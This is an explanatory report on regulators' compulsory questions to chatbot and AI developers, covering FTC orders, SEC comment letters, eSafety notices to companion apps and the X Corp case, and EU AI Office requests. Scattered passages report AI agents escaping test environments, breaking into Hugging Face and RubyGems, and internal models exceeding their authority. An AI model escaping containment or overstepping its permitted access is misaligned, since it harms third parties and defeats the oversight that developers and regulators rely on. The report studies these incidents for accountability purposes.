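### The FTC's order to seven chatbot companies

In September 2025, the FTC announced 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI for a study of how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The seven orders cover six corporate groups because Meta owns Instagram. Anthropic didn't receive an order. The commissioners voted 3-0 for the study.

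The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered items, most with several parts, and generally covers the period since January 1, 2022. Each company had 45 days from receiving the order to file its report. By day 14, it had to identify every question it couldn't fully answer because someone else held the information, and give the holder's name and address. A company official had to swear to the final report.

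For any other incomplete answer, the company must provide what it has and explain "in what respects and why the answer is incomplete". An official could request a similar response in a letter, such as "not measured" or "declined", but here the explanation is part of a sworn document. If OpenAI only estimates its users' ages, for example, it must supply figures based on those estimates and explain their limits.

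#### Measuring, testing and monitoring harm

Items 11 to 14 cover a chatbot from development to everyday use. The FTC first asks how each company trained, tested and audited its product before release, and whether this differed by age group. It then asks how the company decided which harms to monitor and which definitions, metrics and thresholds it used.

For each assessment of harm before release, the company must give the version it tested, the date it released that version, the harms it found, and the main metrics and thresholds it applied. It must also give the job titles and qualifications of the people who did the assessment, and the job title of whoever approved the release. An investigator could use these answers to check whether the company released a version that had failed its own standard.

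The FTC asks how the company detects harm after release, whether with software, human reviewers or a complaint system. It also asks for the results of any tests of safeguards.

The most revealing questions may be about safeguards that never reached users. A company has to list every measure it considered or tested and explain why it rejected any of them. Suppose a developer found that a time limit for teenagers reduced distressing conversations, then dropped the limit because teenagers used the chatbot less. The developer would be unlikely to mention this in a system card, but would have to include it in a complete answer to the FTC. The FTC also asks how each company makes money from its users' time, so staff could see how much revenue the time limit would have cost.

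In Item 9, the FTC asks companies for their public statements about features, accuracy, risks and intended audience, and for any information they gave app stores to obtain an age rating. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 challenge ChatGPT's "13+" rating, so OpenAI's answer could matter to them, although they have no automatic right to see it.

#### Definitions that the FTC imposes

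The FTC defines a "negative impact" as "any actual or potential adverse effect" related to a chatbot's replies, use, design or software. This includes excessive use, so a company can't leave out compulsive use because each reply was harmless. A "mitigation measure" is anything designed to make a negative impact less common or less severe, from retraining the model to parental controls.

Because companies might not classify every problem as a harm, the FTC also requires them to report on "common complaint topics". These are the ten subjects users complain about most, excluding technical faults and problems the company already counts as negative impacts. If thousands of parents complain that a chatbot discourages their children from seeing friends, and the subject is among the ten most common, the company must report on it even if its safety team has no category for it.

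These definitions prevent some evasions but don't make the companies' answers comparable. "Negative impact" is so broad that each company will divide it into its own categories. The table shows what the FTC asks about each part of a safety metric and what a company might still leave out.

| Part of a metric | What the FTC asks for | What a company might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The harms it monitors and how it defines them | How its definitions differ from other companies' |
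| Numerator | Monthly complaints, and each harmful reply it has recorded | Harm that nobody reported or detected |
| Denominator | Monthly numbers of users | The number of conversations it checked for harm |
| Grader | The detection method and the staff's qualifications | How often the software is wrong |
| Comparison | Results of tests of safeguards | The same test on an earlier version |
| Uncertainty | Nothing specific | The margin of error |
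| Version | The version and release date for each assessment | Exact settings during the test |

Some of this information may appear in the documents that companies supply. But for many items, the FTC asks for documents "sufficient to show" the answer rather than all relevant ones. This keeps responses manageable but lets the company choose which documents to send. For example, a company could send an internal guide to show how its monitoring works and leave out an internal complaint that nobody follows the guide. The FTC partly guards against this by separately demanding all documents about concerns that employees or contractors raised over negative impacts.

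The FTC requires companies to list each reply that they have associated with a negative impact, along with the date and the user's age group, if known. A short list may mean only that a company barely looked for harm, so FTC staff would have to read the lists alongside the companies' descriptions of their monitoring before deciding which chatbot was safer.

#### Monthly data by age group

The FTC's age groups are children under 13, teenagers from 13 to 17, young adults from 18 to 24, and people aged 25 or older. The FTC also defines "minors" as everyone under 18. Because that category overlaps with the first two groups, the FTC asks companies to report monthly user and revenue figures in groups that don't overlap. Companies that already use narrower age ranges for people under 25 must use those too.

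In Item 8, the FTC asks for monthly figures on users, subscribers and time spent on each product. That is 21 figures a month if each percentile is counted separately. Reporting them for four age groups and for all users combined brings the total to 105 a month, or 3,780 over three years, for one chatbot. The FTC also asks for monthly revenue by age group and monthly complaints about the chatbot's replies, broken down by topic and age group.

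With this much detail, the FTC can notice changes that an annual average would hide. If complaints from teenagers doubled in the month after a new version came out, staff could ask what had changed. They could also divide those complaints by the number of teenage users to see whether they had risen only because more teenagers were using the product.

The FTC asks for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of time spent, which are the times that half, three-quarters and 95 percent of users don't exceed. These figures can reveal heavy users whom an average, such as OpenAI's later figure for teenagers, may hide. If 6 percent of teenagers spent three hours a day on a chatbot and the rest spent five minutes, the 95th percentile would be three hours.

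The 95th percentile still misses heavy users if they make up less than 5 percent of the total. If 4 percent of teenagers spent three hours a day and everyone else spent five minutes, all three figures would be five minutes. Among a million teenage users, the figures would miss 40,000 heavy users. Asking for the 99th percentile as well would have revealed them.

Comparing companies is harder because the FTC doesn't define a chat session and instead asks each company to explain its own definition. One company might start a new session after ten minutes without a message and another might wait until the next day, which would make the second company's sessions look fewer and longer. Minutes per day are easier to compare if companies agree on whether to count an open but idle window. The figures also cover only US users, so they can't be checked directly against OpenAI's global estimates of users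 in distress.

#### Whether the study has produced findings

Companies can ask FTC staff to narrow an item or change a definition, and the FTC encourages them to discuss this early. The seven companies may therefore have answered narrower questions than those in the published order, so readers of any eventual report would need to check what the FTC finally required.

It isn't clear whether the FTC has published any findings from its chatbot study. Axios and other outlets didn't mention any when they covered the FTC's later investigation of AI companies in autumn 2026, though that is only weak evidence that none exist. A long wait would be normal. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to file special reports in December 2020 and published its staff's findings in September 2024. If the chatbot study took as long, its findings would appear in mid-2029. The FTC would combine or anonymize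 any confidential information, so readers might not learn which company was responsible for a troubling figure.

The FTC can also send good questions to the wrong companies. The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that the agency criticized its own 2024 study of personalized pricing for examining only consultancies, not the businesses that set prices, and said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". On October 28, 2026, the FTC sent orders to nine companies in industries such as airlines and food delivery, again with a 45-day deadline. The chatbot study avoids that mistake because its orders went to companies that run the chatbots.

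### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike the chatbot study, this investigation could lead directly to a lawsuit.

According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was seeking information about potential consumer protection violations but declined to comment further. The other details of the demands come from one unnamed person who spoke to Axios. That person said each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The person also said the FTC would later send demands to other AI organizations and planned to make top executives testify.

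The last prediction proved at least partly right. Curi (2026), in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the FTC had sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives on October 26. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this on the record and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming the people or the companies. The confirmation makes the unnamed source's other details more believable, but the FTC hasn't published either demand, so outsiders can't check how the questions are worded.

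If the description is accurate, investigators can put a company's incident records and marketing in date order to see what it knew when it made each assurance.

Testimony can supply information that documents leave out. A release form might show that a manager approved a model despite a failed test, but not why. An investigator can ask the manager for the reason under oath and, as in a briefing, follow up immediately.

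OpenAI told Axios that it would work constructively with the FTC, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He said reviews of the logs showed that the systems had followed instructions and hadn't acted on their own. If the FTC adopts that view, developers would find it harder to describe an incident as unpredictable machine behavior.

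Ferguson also helps lead a White House task force that ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The reports could help the FTC by giving it a dated record of what each company knew. According to Infobae, Ars Technica observed that Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some incidents.

As of November 4, 2026, the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI. It hadn't named the Anthropic executives who were to testify, given a date for their testimony, or confirmed whether it had also demanded testimony from OpenAI's executives. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation also includes METR, the research group that examined OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's inclusion doesn't mean that the FTC suspects it of anything, since it may hold useful evidence.

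### Questions from the securities regulator

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on the same day the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. In the filing, it warned potential investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, can question anything in the filing, including that warning.

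SEC staff ask those questions in comment letters. After reading a company's filing, they ask it to clarify a statement, define a term or support a claim. The company replies in writing and often revises the filing, and the staff may then send more questions. Although a comment letter isn't a subpoena, the staff can delay a company's registration while important questions remain open, and the company can't complete a public sale of shares until the registration takes effect. For a company hoping to raise billions of dollars, a delay of a few weeks may be a stronger incentive to answer than the FTC's daily fine.

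In 2020, the SEC issued guidance for companies that publish performance metrics such as monthly users. They should define the metric, explain how they calculate it and say why it is useful to investors. If a company changes its method, it should consider disclosing the change, the reason and the effect on the results. OpenAI's two sets of safety scores from autumn 2025 would have been much easier to understand with that information.

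Suppose a developer wrote in its filing that its model "refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests". SEC staff could ask what counts as dangerous, who wrote the requests, and whether the figure applies to the product that customers use. They could also ask the company to support the claim or remove it. This approach would work only for claims that matter to investors. A chatbot's effect on a small number of teenagers might seem financially unimportant until it led to lawsuits or new laws.

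The SEC publishes comment letters and companies' replies on its website at least 20 business days after it finishes a review. Even if the staff had finished reviewing Anthropic's filing on the day the company made it public, the letters couldn't have appeared before late November 2026. Investors may therefore buy the shares before they can read what the SEC asked about the company's safety claims, if it asked anything.

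### What X Corp's incomplete answers cost

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has taken X, formerly Twitter, to court over an incomplete answer to a notice about child sexual abuse material on the platform. eSafety used the same power in October 2025 to question four AI companion services, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*.

On February 22, 2023, eSafety sent Twitter 31 questions and gave it 35 days to reply. In most of them, eSafety first asked for a yes, a no or a number, then for an explanation. Twitter replied on the last day. It said that in some areas data wasn't available or had other limitations, and that it welcomed follow-up questions.

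In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), X Corp admitted that it could have provided more information by the deadline. It had left five questions or parts of questions blank and answered another 25 only partly, leaving gaps in 14 of the 31 questions. Information Age's *X to pay $750,000 over Australian child safety failures* reports that the gaps concerned subjects such as how quickly Twitter responded to reports of abuse material and how it detected abuse in live video.

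eSafety got the missing information fairly quickly. It wrote to the company on April 6 with a list of the gaps, and the company addressed them on May 5, 37 days after the original deadline. The next three years were about whether it had to pay for being late.

#### Three arguments that failed

In October 2023, eSafety fined X Corp A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each of the 37 days. X Corp could have avoided a penalty case by paying, without admitting anything. It went to court instead and lost in the Federal Court of Australia (*X Corp v eSafety Commissioner*, 2024).

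X Corp mainly argued that only the company that received eSafety's notice could have a duty to answer it, and that this company, Twitter Inc, no longer existed. Twitter Inc had merged into X Corp on March 15, 2023, two weeks before the answers were due. Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected the argument. Australian law required him to use the law of Nevada, where X Corp is incorporated, to decide which of Twitter Inc's obligations X Corp had taken on. Under Nevada law, the surviving company in a merger takes on all the other's liabilities, and he held that these include duties to a regulator as well as debts.

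The argument was also awkward because X Corp had acknowledged in writing to eSafety, less than four weeks before it sued, that it was obliged to comply with such notices. It claimed at the time that it had already answered as fully as it could.

X Corp also argued that eSafety had extended the deadline for the original notice. When the company asked for more time to answer the follow-up questions, eSafety replied that the commissioner had "decided to grant an extension" until May 5. If that extension had applied to the original notice, X Corp couldn't have been late before then. The judge found that it didn't apply, but eSafety could have prevented the dispute by adding that the original deadline still stood.

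Third, X Corp argued that the fine was invalid because eSafety hadn't stated, as the law requires, where the violation took place. The judge agreed that the detail was missing but upheld the fine because the omission couldn't have harmed the company.

eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that X Corp appealed and lost again in July 2025. If an AI developer receives a transparency notice and then merges with another company, the new company should therefore expect to have to answer it.

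#### The penalty

On May 21, 2026, Justice Wheelahan ordered X Corp to pay A$650,000 (about US$465,000), plus A$100,000 toward eSafety's legal costs. The two sides had agreed on these amounts, but he still had to decide whether they were appropriate.

He accepted that the violation was short, that Twitter hadn't received such a notice before, and that the way it stored its data made answering time-consuming. These reasons for leniency reduced the penalty only slightly, to about 95 percent of the A$687,500 maximum. He wanted the penalty to deter a large company and not be "simply a cost of doing business".

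The A$650,000 penalty equals about an hour and a half of X's revenue, which Information Age, citing Bloomberg, puts at A$3.63 billion for 2024. The law didn't allow the judge to set a much higher penalty. A maximum of 3 percent of annual revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, would have allowed up to about A$109 million.

Going to court cost X Corp A$139,500 more than paying the original fine would have, plus its own legal fees, and led to a public declaration that it had broken the law. But it delayed payment by more than two years. Google, which also fell short in its answers to eSafety in 2023, received only a warning.

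The case leaves a problem for anyone who wants to use the same power on AI developers. eSafety asked Twitter to report on the year to January 2023, but the judge noted in 2024 that most of eSafety's questions were about the present. A chatbot company could answer similar questions by describing a model it had released the week before, and reveal nothing about the model that had caused concern.

The law requires companies to answer only as far as they are "capable of doing so". X Corp admitted that it could have done more, so the court did not have to decide how much effort the law requires. Suppose eSafety asked a chatbot company how many Australian children had discussed suicide with its product last year, and the company replied that it had never counted. The company would have the chat logs and could search them with software, perhaps in a few days. A court might consider it capable of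 answering, but no judge has yet ruled on this question.

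## What compulsory answers and follow-up questions have shown

At least two chatbot companies have told eSafety that they don't have error rates it asked for. In October 2025, eSafety asked four AI companion services for the error rate of each tool they used to detect harmful material. Chub AI replied that it had none. Nomi said that it no longer recorded the rates it once had for some tools, and that it didn't know the rates for the others.

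These answers are more useful than letters, which often get no reply. The companies had to answer or risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety. An official now knows that two of them were running safety tools without a current record of how often the tools failed.

### eSafety's questions to four companion services

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, summarizes the answers of Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI to notices dated October 16, 2025. All four are among the most popular companion services with Australian children. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 5 percent had used Character.AI, which would be about 125,000 children nationally. Only 0.3 percent had used Nomi, or roughly six of the children in the survey. eSafety stressed that sending a notice didn't mean it was more worried about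 these companies than about others.

Most of the questions covered July 1 to September 30, 2025, or the situation on September 30. This was an improvement on the notice to Twitter, whose questions were mostly about the present.

eSafety asked how each company checked users' ages, what it did about users who broke its rules, and how many people worked on safety. It also asked for the name, version and type of every model in use, and for the tools that screened training data, users' messages and the models' replies. Another question was about red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The notices defined this and other technical terms.

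None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, the age users gave at sign-up, or both. Their other answers differed more.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 dedicated, out of 7 employees | 0 dedicated |
| Action against underage users | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |
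| Models with no check of users' messages for self-harm | None | 22 percent | 50 percent | All |
| Models with no check of replies for self-harm | None | 11 percent | 17 or 83 percent | 89 percent |
| Error rates of safety tools | Uses other measures | "High", "medium" or "low" | Unknown or no longer recorded | Not available |

The shares without a check exclude models that eSafety didn't expect a company to check, such as those that only turn text into speech, so Chub AI has 89 percent in that row rather than 100, even though it checked no replies.

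eSafety gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models whose replies weren't checked for harmful content. For self-harm, the share is 17 percent in the main text but 83 percent in the description of the accompanying chart. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way, at 33 and 67 percent. Somebody probably confused the share of models that had a check with the share that didn't. The percentages fit a total of six models, so either one or five of them could have produced replies about self-harm that no tool examined. Nomi's original answer would show which figures are right, but eSafety publishes only summaries of the answers.

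### Numbers that are hard to compare

The companies counted their safety staff differently. Character.AI's 37 people were 16 moderators, 16 other safety staff, and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. Chai's 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40 percent of their time on it. Nomi reported no dedicated staff but said its employees spend time on safety. If all seven employees spent one day a week on it, that would equal 1.4 full-time staff. Asking for hours worked would have produced more comparable answers.

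eSafety also asked how many user reports of harmful material each company had received worldwide and confirmed as breaches of its terms of service. In three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 642 about self-harm and 1,527 about child sexual abuse material. Chai confirmed 504, 28 and 8.

Character.AI had six times as many confirmed reports as Chai about pornography, 23 times as many about self-harm, and 191 times as many about child sexual abuse material. If Character.AI's larger number of users were the only reason, the ratio should be about the same in each category. The two services' users may behave differently, or Character.AI may make such reports easier to submit. It may also confirm a larger share of the reports it receives.

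Chub AI confirmed 47 reports about child sexual abuse material, all concerning drawings and all from outside specialists. It had no figures for pornography or self-harm because its terms of service mentioned neither, so neither counted as a breach. A company that bans less will have fewer breaches to report, even if its chatbot produces just as much harmful material.

The question about error rates had a different weakness. eSafety defined the error rate as the percentage of a tool's predictions that are wrong. Suppose two in every 1,000 messages are about self-harm. A tool that flags nothing is wrong about only those two, so its error rate is 0.2 percent even though it misses every message about self-harm.

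Character.AI replied that its methods don't translate into an error rate. It said it measures precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful messages that the tool flags. These measures are better than an error rate for rare events, and the tool in the example would have a recall of zero. But eSafety's summary doesn't include Character.AI's figures for either. Chai's "high", "medium" and "low" are even harder to use, because nobody outside the company knows the cutoffs between them.

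### Rules, assurances and practice

eSafety didn't set out to compare the companies' advertising with their answers. The gaps it found are mostly between what a company's rules or assurances would lead a user to expect and what the company did.

Chai's terms of service set a minimum age, but Chai took no action when it found users under that age. All four companies told eSafety that they consider self-harm material unlawful or harmful. Yet Chub AI had no rule against encouraging suicide, didn't look for messages about self-harm, and took no action on the subject. To keep adult content out of its chatbots' replies, Chub AI relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce it, but didn't check whether they did.

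Chub AI also said that from July 2025 it had "completely blocked" adult companions for all users in Australia. But Australians who searched for some companions saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN." A VPN makes a user appear to be in another country, so Chub AI was telling people how to get around its own block. The company's answer may have been literally true, but on its own it would have misled readers about how well the block worked.

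Character.AI had the most safeguards of the four, but according to its answers, it banned or suspended users who asked its chatbot for new child sexual abuse material only if it detected such material in the chatbot's reply. Any user whose request the chatbot refused could therefore try again.

It isn't always clear that a gap exists. eSafety lists Chai among the three companies that didn't direct users to support when they detected self-harm in a message. Elsewhere in the report, Chai says it passes such messages to a different model, which provides "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Those resources might be a crisis hotline or only a few supportive sentences. eSafety could find out by asking Chai for ten of the replies.

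eSafety also went slightly further in its press release than the answers allowed, writing that Chai and Nomi didn't report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. The full report says only that neither company stated that it did. They may well have made no reports, but a company can also leave something out of an answer by mistake. Asking each company how many reports it had made, including zero, would have removed the doubt.

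One of Chai's answers depended on an outside partner that ran one of Chai's models and, according to Chai, checked users' messages but not the model's replies. Chai could describe this arrangement but may not have been able to explain how well the partner's checks worked. In its 2025 study of chatbots, the FTC dealt with this problem by requiring companies to name whoever held the missing information.

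### What changed after the notices

By the time eSafety published its report, all four services had changed or promised to change.

| Company | Change |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | Stopped offering free chat in Australia |
| Nomi | Added a hidden instruction to each companion to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm, and promised further age checks |
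| Chub AI | Withdrew from Australia |

eSafety called the improved age checks and Chub AI's withdrawal positive developments, and said that they followed the notices. The dates make it hard to tell how much the notices contributed. eSafety's own report has Chub AI blocking Australian users on October 1, 2025, which is 15 days before the notices went out. Earlier contact with eSafety could have prompted the withdrawal, but the notice itself could not.

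Chai told eSafety that it offered no free access in Australia as of March 8, 2026. The next day, new industry codes took effect that require companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit material and other age-restricted content from children. Companies that defy an order to comply with Australia's online safety codes face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, which gives them a much stronger reason to change a product than an unflattering report does. Requiring a paid subscription doesn't verify age, since a teenager with a bank card could buy one.

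The notices probably had their clearest effect on what the companies disclosed. Before publishing its report, eSafety consulted them again, and Character.AI and Chai reported their changes. Without that step, the report would have described the two services as they were six months earlier.

### The AI Office's first requests

In Europe, the AI Office began with informal contacts. On July 31, 2026, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's break-ins by AI agents before the incidents became public. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes one official who said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2.

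The Commission sent its first information requests to AI companies in late August, though sources disagree about the day. Mondaq dates the first requests to August 29. But on August 26, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had already sent requests that week, citing an interview with Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the same that day, citing a Commission spokesman. At least some requests must therefore have gone out by August 26, although others may have followed on the 29th.

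The AI Office sent two sets of requests, one about safety and one about copyright. News reports often combine them and give the impression that more than 30 companies had to answer questions about escaped agents.

| | Safety requests | Copyright requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | About 20 companies, or more than 30 |
| Subjects | Security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release | Copyright compliance and summaries of training data |
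| How the AI Office chose them | It selected some developers of the most advanced models | They hadn't published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions |

The figures of about 10 and about 20 are Virkkunen's, quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq give more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, while Borak gives more than 30 for both sets combined. Borak is probably right, because Virkkunen's figures add up to about 30.

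In the safety requests, the AI Office asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside testers get, what companies do with the testers' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

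The exact wording of the questions isn't public, so it's hard to know how easily a company could evade them. But Virkkunen said the AI Office sent companies guidance with the requests on how outside testing should be done. A company that replies "independent experts tested our model" can therefore expect the AI Office to compare those tests with the guidance.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the office judged the documents insufficient before sending its requests. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, hadn't verified this independently. If the report is right, the voluntary documents still helped by showing the AI Office what the companies had left out.

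Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers didn't receive a safety request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The AI Office may therefore have had questions for a company that didn't receive a request.

### The questions of November 6

By November 9, every company had answered the safety requests. The AI Office was still analyzing the replies, but it had already sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6. Virkkunen explained why to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon, and Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* gives the fullest account of what she said.

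The AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had since changed their practices. The companies must report serious incidents under the AI Act, and Virkkunen confirmed that they had sent reports. But the Commission lacked complete information about the incidents. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

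This doesn't necessarily conflict with the officials' statement in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents first. The officials were talking about the break-ins that the two companies disclosed that month, and Virkkunen may have had other cases in mind. She didn't say which cases the Commission had read about in the press, or whether OpenAI or Anthropic was responsible for them.

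Separate incident reports are a poor substitute for a total, because a regulator that receives five reports, each accurate and complete, still can't tell whether there were five incidents or fifty.

The accounts of the interview don't make clear whether the November questions had the same legal force as the August requests. Some news outlets had already described the AI Office's work as an investigation, including Punto Informatico in October, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen describes requests for information as the usual first step and says investigations could come later, so the AI Office was probably still gathering facts.

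As of late November 2026, the Commission had published neither the companies' answers nor any decision based on them. According to the Commission, the independent scientists who advise it on the AI Act held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. They met again on November 23 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), but no findings about OpenAI or Anthropic have followed.

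### What a second round can add

Regulators most often send follow-up questions because an answer left something out. After Twitter replied incompletely in 2023, eSafety sent it a list of the gaps and received the missing information within a month. A list works because the company can no longer claim that it misunderstood the request.

The AI Office's November questions are the best published example of a regulator trying to obtain a missing total. The answer will still have limits, because a company can count only the incidents it has noticed. The AI Office could use the cases it learned of from the press to estimate how many the company missed. As an invented example, suppose a developer reports 20 incidents, while journalists independently find 10, of which 8 are on the developer's list. The developer noticed 8 of the journalists' 10, or 80 percent. If it also noticed 80 percent of all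 incidents, the total is about 25:

estimated total = developer's incidents × journalists' incidents ÷ incidents on both lists = 20 × 10 ÷ 8 = 25

This assumes that journalists are as likely to find an incident the developer missed as one it noticed. But large break-ins are easier for everyone to notice, so the true total would probably be higher than 25.

A company's incident total also depends on which incidents it counts. An incident "in Europe" could be one that damaged a European company, reached a computer in Europe, or affected people there. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing, which gives a company another possible reason to leave incidents out.

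A second round of questions is a good time to settle such definitions, because the first answers show where companies read a question differently. Neither eSafety nor the AI Office has published an example of doing this. eSafety has ample material to do so, and could ask all four companion services for the precision and recall of each tool, the hours their staff spend on safety, and the number of harmful replies counted under one shared set of rules.

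Comparing companies helps a regulator decide what to ask next. If Character.AI can measure the recall of its tools, eSafety can ask the other three why they don't. Nomi might fairly reply that it has only seven employees, but that excuse wouldn't work for a large developer. Casar made a similar comparison in his second letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, pointing out that neither had said how often its internal models exceeded their authority.

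The AI Office's comparison will cover fewer organizations than it could. Punto Informatico reports that in her October 9 remarks to the scientists, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and organizations that test models independently. She named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions. If those two companies now report the most incidents, that may be because the AI Office asked them to count.

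A regulator that sends follow-up questions can also compare a company's earlier answer with later events. If an agent escaped after its developer had told the AI Office that it couldn't, the office could ask when the developer realized its answer was wrong. No regulator has yet published an example of doing this with an AI developer. The closest is Virkkunen's remark about the press, since the Commission evidently compared news stories with the incident reports it had received.

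eSafety has several answers that it could check in this way. Character.AI told it that it was working on a tool to detect when a user's mood turns negative, and Nomi promised further age checks. However, the notices to the four companies were one-off demands, so no second report is due. eSafety can also require regular reports, and has done so for mainstream online services. A briefing in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026) mentions two published reports in that series, on child sexual exploitation and abuse, and a third on the way. With regular reports, a company knows that the same question is coming back, and has a reason to start counting.

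eSafety has since turned to the new codes. In eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, it says that it is requiring providers, including AI companies, to demonstrate how they meet their obligations to protect children from age-restricted material. Nomi's promise of better age checks would be an obvious place to start.

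## Legal limits on what can be asked, answered and published

When the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first requests for information in August 2026, either company could have objected that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. It isn't public whether either did. Developers can also argue that an answer must stay confidential, that the US Constitution protects them from having to speak, or that an official is punishing them for their views. All these protections exist for good reasons, but a developer can also use them to avoid an awkward question.

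### Models that are still in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market (makes it available in the EU for the first time) or into service. This exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release on the market (Springlex, 2024).

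Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no power over the summer's break-ins, because they happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the competition lawyer Huijts also considers testing before release generally outside the Act.

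An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading. The Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took much the same position on the record in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

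In a statement to Soares (2026), reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission also made the broader claim that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Lawyers and the Commission therefore disagree most about two of the situations in this table.

| Situation | The lawyers' reading | The Commission's reading |
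|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves in a test and stays inside it | Not covered | No enforcement during testing |
| A model escapes a test and affects a company in the EU | Not covered | Covered |
| A developer tests a model, then releases it in the EU | The release is covered, but the earlier tests aren't | The duty to manage risks covers the tests too |
| A model is already on sale in the EU | Covered | Covered |

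The wording of Article 2(8) favors the lawyers because it contains no exception for accidents. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much either, since the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an unplanned break-in.

Article 52 gives the Commission a better argument. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will qualify as one of the most capable, and the Act's preamble explains that they can know this before training ends. The duty can therefore begin during training, which would be odd if the Act did not apply before release. But notifying the Commission of a model is a much narrower duty than answering questions about every test, and a court could accept the first duty without accepting the second.

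The best reason to exclude testing is that researchers need to provoke dangerous behavior to understand it. A developer that had to explain every alarming test result to a regulator might run fewer or easier tests. This reason is much weaker when an agent escapes the test environment, because the people whose systems it enters never agreed to take part in the experiment.

If the lawyers are right, the public could lose information about some of the most serious failures. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged one missing report, which it considered mandatory under the Act. OpenAI hadn't reported that its models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. On the lawyers' reading, OpenAI may not have had to report this to the Commission.

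It is also unclear whether the Act's duties cover models that only a company's own staff use. According to the Act's preamble, the duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for the next version of ChatGPT could be classed as purely internal or as essential to a product. The AI Office should expect a dispute over this if it asks Casar's question about how often internal models exceeded their authority.

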